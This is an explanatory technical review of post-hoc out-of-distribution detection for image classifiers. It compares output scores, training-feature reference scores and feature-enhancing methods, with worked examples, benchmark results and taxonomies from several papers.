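# Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs Without Outlier Training: Score Functions, Training-Feature Statistics and Feature-Enhancing Methods

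## Background: a classifier, an unfamiliar input and a threshold

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising, while a trained model is in use, inputs that do not come from the same distribution as its training data. These inputs are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and the rest are called in-distribution (ID). Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which assign every image to one of a fixed list of classes, whatever the image shows. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. Because it has no class for "not food", it labels each face as a dish. The same kind of mistake can be more harmful in a driving system or a diagnostic model. A detector is a second component that gives each input a number, its score, and sets aside the inputs whose score is too low.

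### How an unfamiliar input gets a confident label

A neural classifier passes an image through a series of layers. The second-to-last layer produces a vector of activations called the features, z. In many networks these features have just passed through a ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero, and such features are called rectified. The last layer is linear. It multiplies the features by a matrix of last-layer weights, W, and adds a bias vector, b, which gives one raw score per class:

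f = Wz + b

These raw scores are the logits. Each row of W belongs to one class and holds the weight of every feature for that class. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

The class with the largest p_k is the prediction, and people usually read that largest value as the classifier's confidence.

Part of the problem is the softmax. Its probabilities must sum to one over the known classes, so it cannot assign any probability to "none of these". The exponential also turns a modest lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. With two classes, a logit lead of three gives the leading class a probability of 95%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence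 of 91%.

The deeper problem is in the features, because a classifier is trained only to tell its own classes apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a model for cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs. They tested a version of this with a network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks. Its features for dogs largely overlapped with its features for cats, and a detector that measures distance between features could barely tell the dogs from familiar images (0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing). Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, offer a related explanation of why logits help detect unfamiliar inputs, which is that a low score reflects the absence of familiar features rather than the presence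 of new ones. If so, a dog that activates the cat features would be hard to detect.

Li and colleagues conclude that the whole approach rests on a mistake, because a detector that relies on the classifier's confidence measures uncertainty about which known label fits, not about whether any label fits. A blurred picture of a known animal can leave the classifier very unsure which label is right, even when there is no doubt that one of them is. To estimate how much error is unavoidable, they trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Real detectors don't have the unfamiliar images to train on, yet even this classifier could not cleanly separate the two groups in the harder test sets. A linear classifier isn't necessarily the best possible separator, so the minimum error they report is an estimate, but a detector trained without outliers would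 still find it hard to do better.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a ReLU network's confidence can approach 1 on inputs very far from the training data. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and acts as a linear function plus a constant inside each one. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to the multiplier, and the softmax probability of one class tends to 1. The theorem covers almost every starting input, on the mild condition that no two classes have identical linear parts in that region. It does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues note, because pixel values have an upper limit. Not all classifiers behave this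 way. Hein and colleagues also prove that a radial basis function network, whose output depends on distance to stored training points, gives all classes nearly equal probability far from its data.

### The decision rule and two measures of error

A detector that uses confidence can still work when the classifier is highly confident on noise, because it only needs familiar inputs to tend to score higher than unfamiliar ones. In the digit experiment, the noise images had an average confidence of 91%, but most real digits scored above that average, and a randomly chosen digit scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time.

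The general rule is short. A score function S gives each input x one number, higher for inputs that look in-distribution, and a threshold τ settles the decision:

accept x as ID if S(x) > τ; otherwise reject it as OOD

Whoever runs the detector chooses the threshold τ, normally from the scores of some familiar inputs. Raising τ makes the detector reject more unfamiliar inputs, but also more familiar ones.

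AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score function separates ID from OOD inputs, without requiring a fixed threshold. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting half. Suppose four ID inputs score 9, 7, 6 and 4, and four OOD inputs score 8, 5, 3 and 2. The 9 is higher than all four OOD scores, the 7 and the 6 are each higher than three, and the 4 is higher than two. The ID input therefore scores higher in 12 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Random guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%.

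FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, measures a detector at a single threshold. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. In an example with twenty ID inputs, the lowest score is 2, the next lowest is 4 and the rest are higher. A threshold just below 4 accepts nineteen of the twenty, or 95%. If ten OOD inputs score 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 5, 6 and 8, the detector accepts three of them, so FPR95 is 30%.

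FPR95 depends heavily on the few familiar inputs with the lowest scores, so a change in one of them can move it much more than AUROC. If that one familiar score changes from 4 to 3, the threshold has to drop to just below 3, which lets in six unfamiliar inputs instead of three. FPR95 doubles to 60%, while AUROC falls by less than one percentage point because only three of the two hundred pairs change from wins to ties.

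Neither number depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If ten inputs in a thousand are OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 30% flags seven of them but also flags about fifty of the 990 familiar ones, so roughly one flagged input in eight is OOD.

Papers also differ in which class they call "positive", and this changes what FPR95 means. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) treats ID inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. So does *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark comparing dozens of detectors. Its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), treats OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. AUROC is the same under both conventions, so it is safer to compare across papers.

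### What counts as unfamiliar, and the usual tests

A new input can differ from the training data in two ways. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class absent from training, such as an airplane given to a model trained on cats and dogs, so none of the model's labels is correct. In a covariate shift, the class is known but its appearance has changed, as in a blurry photo or a cartoon of a dog. Most OOD detection targets only semantic shift, on the reasoning that a good classifier should still recognise the blurry dog.

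Detectors do not make this distinction very well. Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and re-collected pictures of known classes to the familiar side of an ImageNet test. The AUROC of the simplest detector, which uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as its score, then fell from 76.0% to 60.8% against similar-looking unfamiliar classes, and most of the other detectors also lost more than ten points. Detectors tend to flag the altered images of known classes as OOD, so they are partly detecting changes in appearance.

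Researchers further divide unfamiliar test images into near-OOD, whose content is close to the training classes, and far-OOD, whose content is remote from them. Near-OOD is usually harder. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls one reason the "familiarity trap": a new class that closely resembles a training class tends to be taken for it with high confidence. (Open-set recognition is an older name for what is nearly the same task.)

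Most published results use one of three training sets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of everyday things, at 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and CIFAR-100 has a hundred. ImageNet-1K has 1.2 million training images in a thousand classes. Zhang and colleagues pair each training set with fixed near and far out-of-distribution sets, listed here with the AUROC of the MSP baseline on a standard residual network.

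| Training set | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets | MSP, near | MSP, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 76.0% | 85.2% |

For the CIFAR models, the near sets show other kinds of objects, while the far sets show handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), textures and scenery. For ImageNet-1K, the near sets are SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories, and NINCO, which has 5,879 hand-picked images. The far sets are nature photographs, textures and a selection from Open Images. Overlap between sets is a recurring problem. For the CIFAR-10 test, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365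 because they showed CIFAR classes.

The meanings of "near" and "far" differ somewhat between rows. In the first OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues defined near-OOD sets as having only a semantic shift and far-OOD sets as also having an obvious covariate shift. Version 1.5 still sorts the CIFAR sets by content. ImageNet-1K's thousand classes cover too much for content to give a clear dividing line, so version 1.5 splits its OOD sets by how badly detectors performed on them. Near-OOD is therefore harder on ImageNet-1K by construction. On CIFAR-100, where the split did not depend on detector performance, MSP does slightly better on the near sets than on the far ones.

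These splits are still commonly used to compare methods. Guglielmo and Masana (2026) use them for all three training sets in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

### Adding a detector without retraining

A post-hoc detector uses the logits or features of an already trained classifier, sometimes after altering them, without changing the training procedure. This is useful where retraining is expensive, and an accepted input can still receive the same label as before. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish post-hoc detectors from test-time methods, which also leave the original training unchanged but use the incoming test inputs to improve detection.

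The main alternative is outlier exposure, which trains or fine-tunes the classifier on example outliers. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) keeps the usual classification loss on familiar images and adds a second term, computed on a large set of other images, that penalises any prediction other than equal probability for every class. For image classifiers, the second term has half the weight of the first. On CIFAR-10, this raised the average AUROC of the MSP score from 89.3% to 97.8%, using test outliers from different datasets than the training outliers.

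Despite that gain, one reason to do without outliers is that the benefit depends on which ones are available. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, outlier exposure scored 88.3% on the near sets for CIFAR-100, compared with 81.1% for the best post-hoc detector, but the training outliers closely resembled one of those near sets. On the far sets it scored 81.4%, and several post-hoc detectors beat it. The researchers left it out of their ImageNet-1K tests because suitable outliers that did not overlap with the test sets were hard to find and no method of this kind had yet been shown to work at that scale.

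### A classifier small enough to compute by hand

Real networks have hundreds or thousands of features, but four are enough to show what a post-hoc detector has to work with. Let the features be rectified, let the bias be zero, and let the three classes A, B and C have these rows in W:

- A = (1, 1, 0, 0)
- B = (0, 0, 1, 1)
- C = (0, 1, 1, 0)

The logit for A is then the sum of the first two features, the logit for B the sum of the last two, and the logit for C the sum of the middle two.

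| Input | Features z | Logit A | Logit B | Logit C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (2, 2, 1, 1) | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Unfamiliar | (5, 0, 0, 0) | 5 + 0 = 5 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The classifier chooses A for both inputs, but A's logit is higher for the unfamiliar input, and its lead over the runner-up is wider, at five against one for the familiar input. The unfamiliar input's features add up to less, 5 against 6. It stands out for a single large activation in the first feature, two and a half times the largest value in the familiar input, and it has zero in the second feature, which class A weights equally. Because the last layer only adds, the logit of 5 doesn't show that it came from one feature alone.

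## How the detectors divide into three families

In the hand-computed example, a detector that scores inputs by their largest logit wrongly ranks the unfamiliar input (5, 0, 0, 0), which scores 5, above the familiar input (2, 2, 1, 1), which scores 4. A better detector could compute a different score from the same logits. It could also compare the features with something fixed beforehand, such as the average features of class A's training images. If that average is (2, 2, 1, 0), the familiar input is 1 away from it and the unfamiliar input is about 3.7 away. Or the detector could still use the largest logit but change the features first. If it caps every feature at 2, the unfamiliar input becomes (2, 0, 0, 0) and its score drops to 2, while the familiar input still scores 4.

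Most post-hoc detectors fall into three families. Output scores work mainly from the classifier's logits or probabilities. Reference scores compare the features with a fixed reference, taken from either training-feature statistics or the last-layer weights. Enhancing methods change the input, the features or the weights, and then apply an existing score to the result.

### Three questions that place a method

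What number does the detector compute? What does its user need besides the trained model? Does it alter the forward pass, the computation that runs from the input through the features to the logits? A single formula has room for all three answers:

S(x) = s(z′, f′, R)

Here z′ and f′ are the features and logits after any alteration, s is the score function, and R is whatever the detector keeps for comparison.

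If z′ or f′ differs from what the unmodified classifier would produce, the method is an enhancing method, whatever s is. If neither differs and s compares the features with R, the method is a reference score. Any other post-hoc method is an output score. Applying these tests in this order puts each method in exactly one family. Whether a method needs training data does not affect its family, and this section later considers whether it should.

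Feature-enhancing methods come first because they are not complete detectors. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that a method that truncates features cannot detect anything without a score function. Published results for ReAct, which caps large features, are therefore results for ReAct plus a score function, usually the energy score.

### The GEN table and its extension

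*GEN* (Liu, Lochman and Zach, 2023) compares detectors by what they need and where they operate. Its own method, GEN, is an output score, a kind of entropy computed from the largest softmax probabilities. The main rows of the comparison are below, with the formulas put into words.

| Method | What it computes or changes | Training data? | Labels? | Works on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Largest softmax probability | No | No | Probabilities |
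| Max logit, energy | Largest logit, or a smoothed version of it | No | No | Logits |
| GEN | Entropy of the largest probabilities | No | No | Probabilities |
| GradNorm | Size of the features times the distance of the probabilities from uniform | No | No | Features, probabilities |
| ODIN | Small change to the input | No | No | Input |
| RankFeat | Removes the dominant component of an earlier layer's features | No | No | Features |
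| ReAct | Caps each feature at b | Yes | No | Features |
| KL Matching | Distance from each class's typical probabilities | Yes | Yes | Probabilities |
| Mahalanobis | Distance from each class's mean features | Yes | Yes | Features |
| ViM | Energy, minus a penalty for features outside the main training directions | Yes | No | Features, logits |

GradNorm is hard to place in one of the three families. It uses the size of the features as well as the output, but it has no stored reference and alters nothing. Under the rule above, it counts as an output score by default.

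Liu and colleagues use "post-hoc" more narrowly than most researchers, only for detectors that need no training data. This excludes Mahalanobis, ViM and even ReAct, which affects comparisons of headline results. On BiT, a large residual network trained on ImageNet-1K, GEN has the highest average AUROC of any single score in their post-hoc group, at 80.0%, but ViM, which they list in a separate group, reaches 90.5%.

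The definition is narrow because companies often deploy classifiers as black boxes and keep the training data confidential. Someone who sees only the probabilities can't even compute the energy score, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities.

Detectors with a "yes" in the training-data column also differ widely in how much they keep from that data. For a network with 2,048 features and a thousand classes, ReAct keeps one number, while Mahalanobis keeps about two million for the class means and about four million for the covariance matrix.

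Guglielmo and Masana extended the comparison in 2026. They sorted the methods into scoring and enhancing, and added one column for settings the user has to choose and another for whether a method suits transformers, whose features are often negative.

| Method | Group | Training data? | Setting to choose | Marked as suiting transformers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Scoring | No | None | Yes |
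| GEN | Scoring | No | γ | Yes |
| ViM | Scoring | Yes | α | Yes |
| Mahalanobis | Scoring | Yes | None | Yes |
| ReAct | Enhancing | Yes | b | Yes |
| ASH-P | Enhancing | No | p | Yes |
| ASH-B, ASH-S, SCALE | Enhancing | No | p | No |
| DICE | Enhancing | Yes | s | Yes |
| RAS | Enhancing | Yes | None | Yes |

The three versions of ASH set most features to zero and differ in what they do with the rest. SCALE multiplies all features by the same factor, and DICE removes some last-layer weights. RAS, Guglielmo and Masana's method, replaces the sorted features with an average training profile.

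The transformer column is a poor guide to performance. It seems to record whether a formula still makes sense when some features are negative. ASH-P has a "yes", but in Guglielmo and Masana's test on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, its AUROC was 22.3%, far worse than guessing. SCALE, which has a "no", got 68.6%. That "no" also applies only to SCALE's original form, since Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026), in *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, repaired it for several such networks by computing its factor from absolute values.

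### Other ways of dividing the field

Yang and colleagues' survey sorts methods by what they use to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Classification-based methods use the classifier's own output. Density-based methods model how probable an input is under the training distribution, and distance-based methods measure how far it is from the known classes. Reconstruction-based methods check how well a model trained on in-distribution images can reconstruct a new one.

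These classes overlap. The survey lists the Mahalanobis detector as a post-hoc output method, a density method and a distance method. If each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution with a shared covariance, the log-density is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, so the last two labels describe the same calculation. The survey also puts outlier exposure under output-based methods, next to post-hoc detection, so readers can't tell from that heading alone whether a method retrains the classifier.

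More recent papers also differ in how they divide detectors. Lu and colleagues divide post-hoc detectors into output, distance, gradient, feature and density types. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) groups them by the information a score uses. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) groups them by how they access the features. Kim and colleagues divide them into logit-based, representation-based and activation-shaping methods. A dash marks a method that does not fit that division.

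| Method | Lu and colleagues | Krumpl and colleagues | Yang and colleagues, *CORE* | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Feature | Classification | Logit | – |
| ReAct | Feature | Hybrid | Activation shaping | Activation shaping |
| ViM | Feature | Hybrid | Hybrid | Representation |
| DICE | – | Hybrid | – | Activation shaping |
| Mahalanobis | Distance | Feature | Feature | Representation |

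The papers agree on how ViM works but classify it by different properties. ViM combines features with logits, so "hybrid" is accurate, but ReAct with an energy score also uses both, and the label doesn't show that only ReAct modifies the features. Krumpl and colleagues use two classifications. Their review of earlier work separates score-based methods from model enhancement and puts ReAct, ASH and SCALE in the enhancement group. Their experiments instead group methods by the information they use, which places all three with ViM.

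Lu and colleagues' feature class is broader still. It includes ODIN, which changes the input, ReAct, which caps features, and ViM, which computes a score without changing either. They also define post-hoc methods as those that leave the model's parameters unchanged, yet they include OPNP, which prunes parameters.

Kim and colleagues' classification comes closest to the three families. The main difference is in their activation-shaping class, which they define as manipulating the activations in the second-to-last layer. They include DICE in this class, although it edits the weights and leaves those activations unchanged. The term "enhancing" covers both kinds of change, as well as ODIN's change to the input.

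*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) instead groups methods by when they need data: during training, in a calibration step afterwards, or only when a new input arrives. This timing matters for the classifiers it studies, which learn new classes in stages, because each stage shifts the features and makes stored statistics out of date. Mahalanobis and ViM fall in the calibration group, and MSP, energy, ASH and SCALE in the inference group. ReAct and DICE count mainly as inference methods, with calibration as a secondary component.

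### Hard cases

ReAct is a feature-enhancing method because it caps the features, but it sets the cap at a high percentile of the training activations. Liu and colleagues tried a variant, ReAct\*, that sets the cap from the current input's features instead. On BiT, the original raised the energy score's average AUROC from 77.4% to 83.7%, while the variant raised it only to 77.7%. On RepVGG, another ImageNet network, the original lowered it from 76.3% to 65.4%, while the variant raised it slightly, to 77.6%.

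This is a weak test of whether ReAct depends on training data, because Liu and colleagues set the variant's cap at the 99.95th percentile of the input's features, which affects only about one of the 2,048. A lower cap might behave quite differently. The variant is still useful for classifying detectors, because it shows that the same operation can be done with or without training data.

DICE edits the last layer rather than the features. It averages each weight's contribution to its class logit over the training set, keeps the weights with the largest averages and sets the rest to zero. This changes the logits, so DICE is an enhancing method. The edit is the same for every input, unlike ReAct's cap, which affects only some, so the result could be described as a slightly different model. DICE still counts as post-hoc because it requires no retraining and the original weights can still be used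 to choose the label.

With ViM, the classifier runs exactly as before. ViM's score is

S(x) = log Σ_k exp(f_k) − α‖z^⊥‖

where z^⊥ is the part of the features that lies outside the main directions of the training features, and α is a scaling constant computed from training data. ViM is therefore a reference score with an output score added to it. The two parts are separable. Liu and colleagues used GEN in place of the energy, multiplying it by the length of z^⊥, and reached 91.6% on BiT, about a point above ViM.

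ODIN divides the logits by a temperature T before the softmax, which changes only the score function, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, which changes the input. The temperature scaling can fairly be called logit-based, but the pixel shift sends a modified image through the whole network, so ODIN as a whole is an enhancing method. It needs no training data, but its inventors tuned it on outliers.

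Despite its name, *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) belongs to none of the families. It replaces the last layer with a quotient of two learned functions, f_i(x) = h_i(x)/g(x), and trains the network with this structure. Liu and colleagues list it among the score-enhancing methods, but Yang and colleagues explicitly exclude it from the post-hoc methods in their survey because it requires retraining, and Zhang and colleagues put it with training methods that use no outlier data.

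However, Generalized ODIN's method for choosing the size of the pixel shift, ε, is post-hoc, meaning it works on a classifier that is already trained. It picks the value that gives familiar validation images the highest total score. Hsu and colleagues applied it to MSP, ODIN and Mahalanobis as well as to their own network.

### Is the data needed a separate axis?

Sorting the same methods by family and by the data they need shows that a detector's family doesn't determine its data requirements. Someone without the training set therefore can't rule out whole families at once.

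| | No training data | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Output scores | MSP, energy, GEN | KL Matching |
| Reference scores | Comparison with the rows of W alone | Mahalanobis, ViM |
| Enhancing methods | ODIN, ASH, SCALE, ReAct\* | ReAct, DICE, RAS |

Detectors in the same family can differ in whether they need training data. KL Matching uses only the classifier's probabilities, but it compares them with typical probabilities for each class, computed from training images. Three of the seven enhancing methods in Guglielmo and Masana's comparison need training data, counting the versions of ASH separately.

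There is still a case for a single axis, because the two questions are correlated. A high logit is already evidence for a class, whereas a feature vector means little until it is compared with something. The only reference for that comparison inside the model is W, so most reference scores use the training set, and Kim and colleagues report that every representation-based method they review requires access to it. An engineer who has lost the training data can tell which methods are still usable more directly from Gupta and colleagues' division, or from Liu and colleagues' narrow use of "post-hoc", than from the three families.

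Sorting detectors only by the data they need would separate ReAct from ReAct\*, which do the same thing to the features, and group ReAct with Mahalanobis, which works differently. It would also hide how methods combine. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns against treating the usual categories as mutually exclusive and presents them as components that can be combined. For example, an energy score needs no training data on its own, but it does when combined with ReAct. It therefore makes more sense to list each method's family, which describes what the detector does, separately from the data it needs.

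### Three senses of "outlier-free"

Neither comparison table has a column for outliers. A paper's claim that its method works "without outliers" may refer to training, tuning or evaluation.

"Without outlier training" means that the classifier was never trained on example outliers. Every post-hoc detector meets this condition, and so does Generalized ODIN, although it retrains the network. Outlier exposure does not meet it, because it trains the classifier on example outliers.

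Tuning, the choice of settings such as ODIN's temperature or ASH's pruning level, is a stricter test. Hsu and colleagues write that the original ODIN procedure tried 21 values of ε on a validation set of half familiar images and half outliers, and kept the one that performed best. It repeated this search for every outlier dataset in the benchmark, so each dataset had its own version of ODIN. The original Mahalanobis detector combined distances from several layers, and it also used a validation set that included outliers to fit each layer's weight. Guglielmo and Masana's comparison lists "none" under settings for the Mahalanobis detector, which is true only of the simpler version that uses a single layer.

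The practice is still common. Guglielmo and Masana note that enhancing methods typically need an outlier dataset to set their parameters. Krumpl and colleagues call the 21 detectors in their study "sample-free" and define post-hoc detection as using no OOD samples for calibration, but they tune any settings on a validation set containing both ID and OOD images. Gupta and colleagues also don't account for tuning in their division. They list ODIN as needing data only at inference, which is true once someone has chosen T and ε.

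Tuning on outliers can be fair if the validation outliers differ from those in the test, because the result then measures how well the settings transfer. However, Hsu and colleagues are concerned that no validation set can cover every kind of outlier, so settings that suit one kind may fail on another.

Testing a detector requires outliers, so an evaluation can be "outlier-free" only in the sense that the test outliers had no influence on the method or its settings. The original ODIN procedure also fails to meet this standard, because it tuned on outliers from the same datasets that it was tested on. GEN has a milder version of the problem. It needs no outliers to run, but Liu and colleagues chose its two settings, γ and the number of probabilities to include, by comparing results on the same outlier sets that they use for their main results. They acknowledge that evaluating directly on the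 test sets is unsuitable for real applications, so they also tested GEN on two scene datasets, SUN and Places, that had played no part in those choices. GEN still came first among the detectors that need no training data, by about one percentage point, and led the detectors that do need it by about three.

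## Scores computed from the classifier's output

An output score reduces a list of logits to one number, so it always loses information. The scores differ in what information they lose and in whether it would have helped distinguish in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs.

### Largest probability, largest logit and energy

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability the classifier assigns to its predicted class, max_k p_k. Hendrycks and Gimpel used it to detect both misclassified and OOD inputs.

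The maximum logit score, max_k f_k, is the classifier's largest output before the softmax. Suppose two of a classifier's three classes are similar dog breeds, and a familiar dog gets the logits (10, 10, 0). Its MSP is only 0.50, because the softmax splits the probability between the breeds, while an unfamiliar input with logits (3, 0, 0) gets 0.91. The maximum logit is 10 for the dog and 3 for the unfamiliar input, so it ranks them correctly. Such splits should be more common when a classifier has many similar classes. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) found that the maximum logit beat earlier detectors on every large-scale task they tried, including tasks where one image can have several labels.

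The energy score uses all the logits:

S_energy(x) = log Σ_k exp(f_k)

The energy is the negative of the energy score, so a familiar input should have low energy and a high score. The score is a smoothed maximum of the logits, at least as large as the largest logit and at most log K above it, where K is the number of classes.

Taking the logarithm of MSP shows how the three scores are related:

log MSP = maximum logit − energy score

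*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) uses this identity to argue against MSP. Both terms on the right tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In one of its examples, a familiar image and a house-number image have MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. By the same identity, the images' largest logits must be about 11.2 and 7.1, so the maximum logit would separate them just as well.

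In the small classifier from the first section, the familiar input has logits 4, 2 and 3. Their exponentials sum to 82.1, which gives an energy score of 4.41 and an MSP of 54.6/82.1 = 0.665. The unfamiliar input has logits 5, 0 and 0, which give an energy score of 5.01 and an MSP of 0.987. Both scores are higher for the unfamiliar input, so both rank the pair wrongly.

Adding a constant to every logit changes the energy score but not MSP. MSP's insensitivity is a disadvantage only if the overall level of the logits carries information. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y for the true class y. It depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't directly set the level of the logits.

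Training still affects the energy. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) repeats the energy paper's finding that cross-entropy training pushes down the energy of familiar inputs, and a short calculation shows why. A small gradient step on the logits raises the true class's logit in proportion to 1 − p_y and lowers every other logit in proportion to its own probability. The energy score then changes in proportion to

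p_y(1 − p_y) − Σ_{k≠y} p_k²

This is positive whenever the true class already has the largest probability. For the familiar input above, it is 0.223 − 0.068 = 0.155. The average logit does not change, so the increase in the score comes from the logits becoming more peaked. But real training changes weights that all inputs share, and no term in the loss prevents the energy score of an unfamiliar input from rising too.

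The energy score can also be interpreted as a log-density, up to a constant, by treating exp(S_energy) as an unnormalised density over inputs. Ordinary classifier training doesn't fit this density to the data, however, so the score need not measure how familiar an input is. Adding a constant to all of an input's logits, with a different constant for each input, can change the density completely without changing any prediction or the training loss.

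The energy score has a more practical problem when there are many classes, because many small logits can outweigh one large logit. For example, an input with a logit of 6 for one class and 0 for the other 999 has an energy score of 7.25, while an input with a logit of 1 for all thousand classes scores 7.91, even though it fits no class in particular. In tests by Liu and colleagues, computing the energy from only the largest logits improved detection on most ImageNet classifiers, but not on the vision transformer ViT.

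### Entropy and GEN

Shannon entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

The detector uses negative entropy, −H, as its score, so confident predictions score high. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) gives the predictions (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) the same score, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95. Like MSP, entropy depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't change when the same constant is added to every logit.

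GEN replaces the Shannon formula with another entropy:

S_GEN(x) = −Σ_{m=1}^{M} p_m^γ (1 − p_m)^γ

Here p_1 is the largest probability, p_2 the next largest, and so on. The exponent γ is between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues use γ = 0.1 and, for ImageNet's thousand classes, M = 100.

The small exponent magnifies small departures from certainty. With two classes and a top probability of 99%, Shannon entropy is only 8% of its maximum, while the GEN sum is 72% of its maximum. This is because each term is roughly (1 − p)^0.1 when p is close to 1, and the tenth root of a small number is much larger than the number itself.

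AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so magnification alone would not improve it. With two classes, MSP, Shannon entropy and GEN all put inputs in the same order. With more classes, the exponent matters because it changes how much weight the small probabilities have. Suppose one input has its probability split 0.7 and 0.3 between two classes, and another has 0.95 on one class and 0.01 on each of five others. MSP and Shannon entropy both rank the second input as more familiar. The GEN sums are 1.71 and 3.89, so GEN ranks the first as more familiar, in effect penalizing a little doubt spread over many classes more than doubt between two.

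Because of the same sensitivity, the score must leave out the least likely classes. If 900 classes have a probability of one in a million each, each adds about 0.25 to the sum, for a total of 226. No term can exceed 0.87, so the likely classes contribute little to it. If the 900 probabilities fall to one in ten million, which makes no practical difference to the prediction, the total drops to 180. Summing only the top M classes removes most of this noise.

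Entropy scores can also be derived as distances from total uncertainty. Let u be the uniform distribution, which gives every class probability 1/K, and let G be any smooth, concave entropy that treats all classes alike. The Bregman divergence, which measures the error of approximating G by a straight line at u, is

D(p‖u) = G(u) − G(p) + (p − u)·∇G(u)

The last term is zero, because all components of ∇G(u) are equal and the components of p − u sum to zero. Since G(u) is a constant, ranking inputs by −G(p) is the same as ranking them by their distance from u. The derivation covers Shannon entropy and the full GEN sum, but not the cut at M classes, which is a practical addition.

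### GradNorm

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, use the size of a gradient as the score. They take the gradient of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the uniform distribution and the softmax output. KL divergence is another measure of how much two distributions differ. They expect familiar inputs to produce larger gradients, and they report that the score lowered average FPR95 by up to 16.33 percentage points compared with the best earlier method.

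For the last-layer weights, the gradient has a simple form. The derivative with respect to the weight that links feature i to class k is (p_k − 1/K)z_i. Adding up the absolute values over all classes and features gives a product:

S_GradNorm(x) = ‖p − u‖₁ · ‖z‖₁

The first factor is the distance of the probabilities from uniform, so it measures much the same thing as entropy. The second is the feature norm, the sum of the features' absolute values. GradNorm can be computed from these two factors without backpropagation.

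### LogitGap

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sorted the logits of familiar and unfamiliar images from largest to smallest. The familiar images tended to have a higher top logit and lower remaining logits. Their score, LogitGap, is the average distance from the top logit to the others:

S_LogitGap(x) = (1/(N − 1)) Σ_{j=2}^{N} (f_1 − f_j)

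The logits are sorted in descending order, and N is the number of logits included in the score. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither LogitGap nor MSP. As the gaps between logits widen, LogitGap keeps growing in proportion to them, while MSP levels off near 1 because it is a probability.

The smallest logits were noisy here too. Liang and colleagues set N to 20% of the classes by default, and detection stayed fairly stable between 20% and 50%. A second version chooses N using at most 100 familiar images and imitation outliers, made by blending the features of familiar images and adding noise.

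They also prove that LogitGap has no more false positives than MSP when the softmax temperature τ, a number that divides every logit, exceeds 2(K − 1). For a thousand classes, τ would have to be above 1,998, while ordinary MSP uses τ = 1. At such high temperatures the softmax is almost linear, and MSP becomes approximately

1/K + (f_1 − average logit)/(Kτ)

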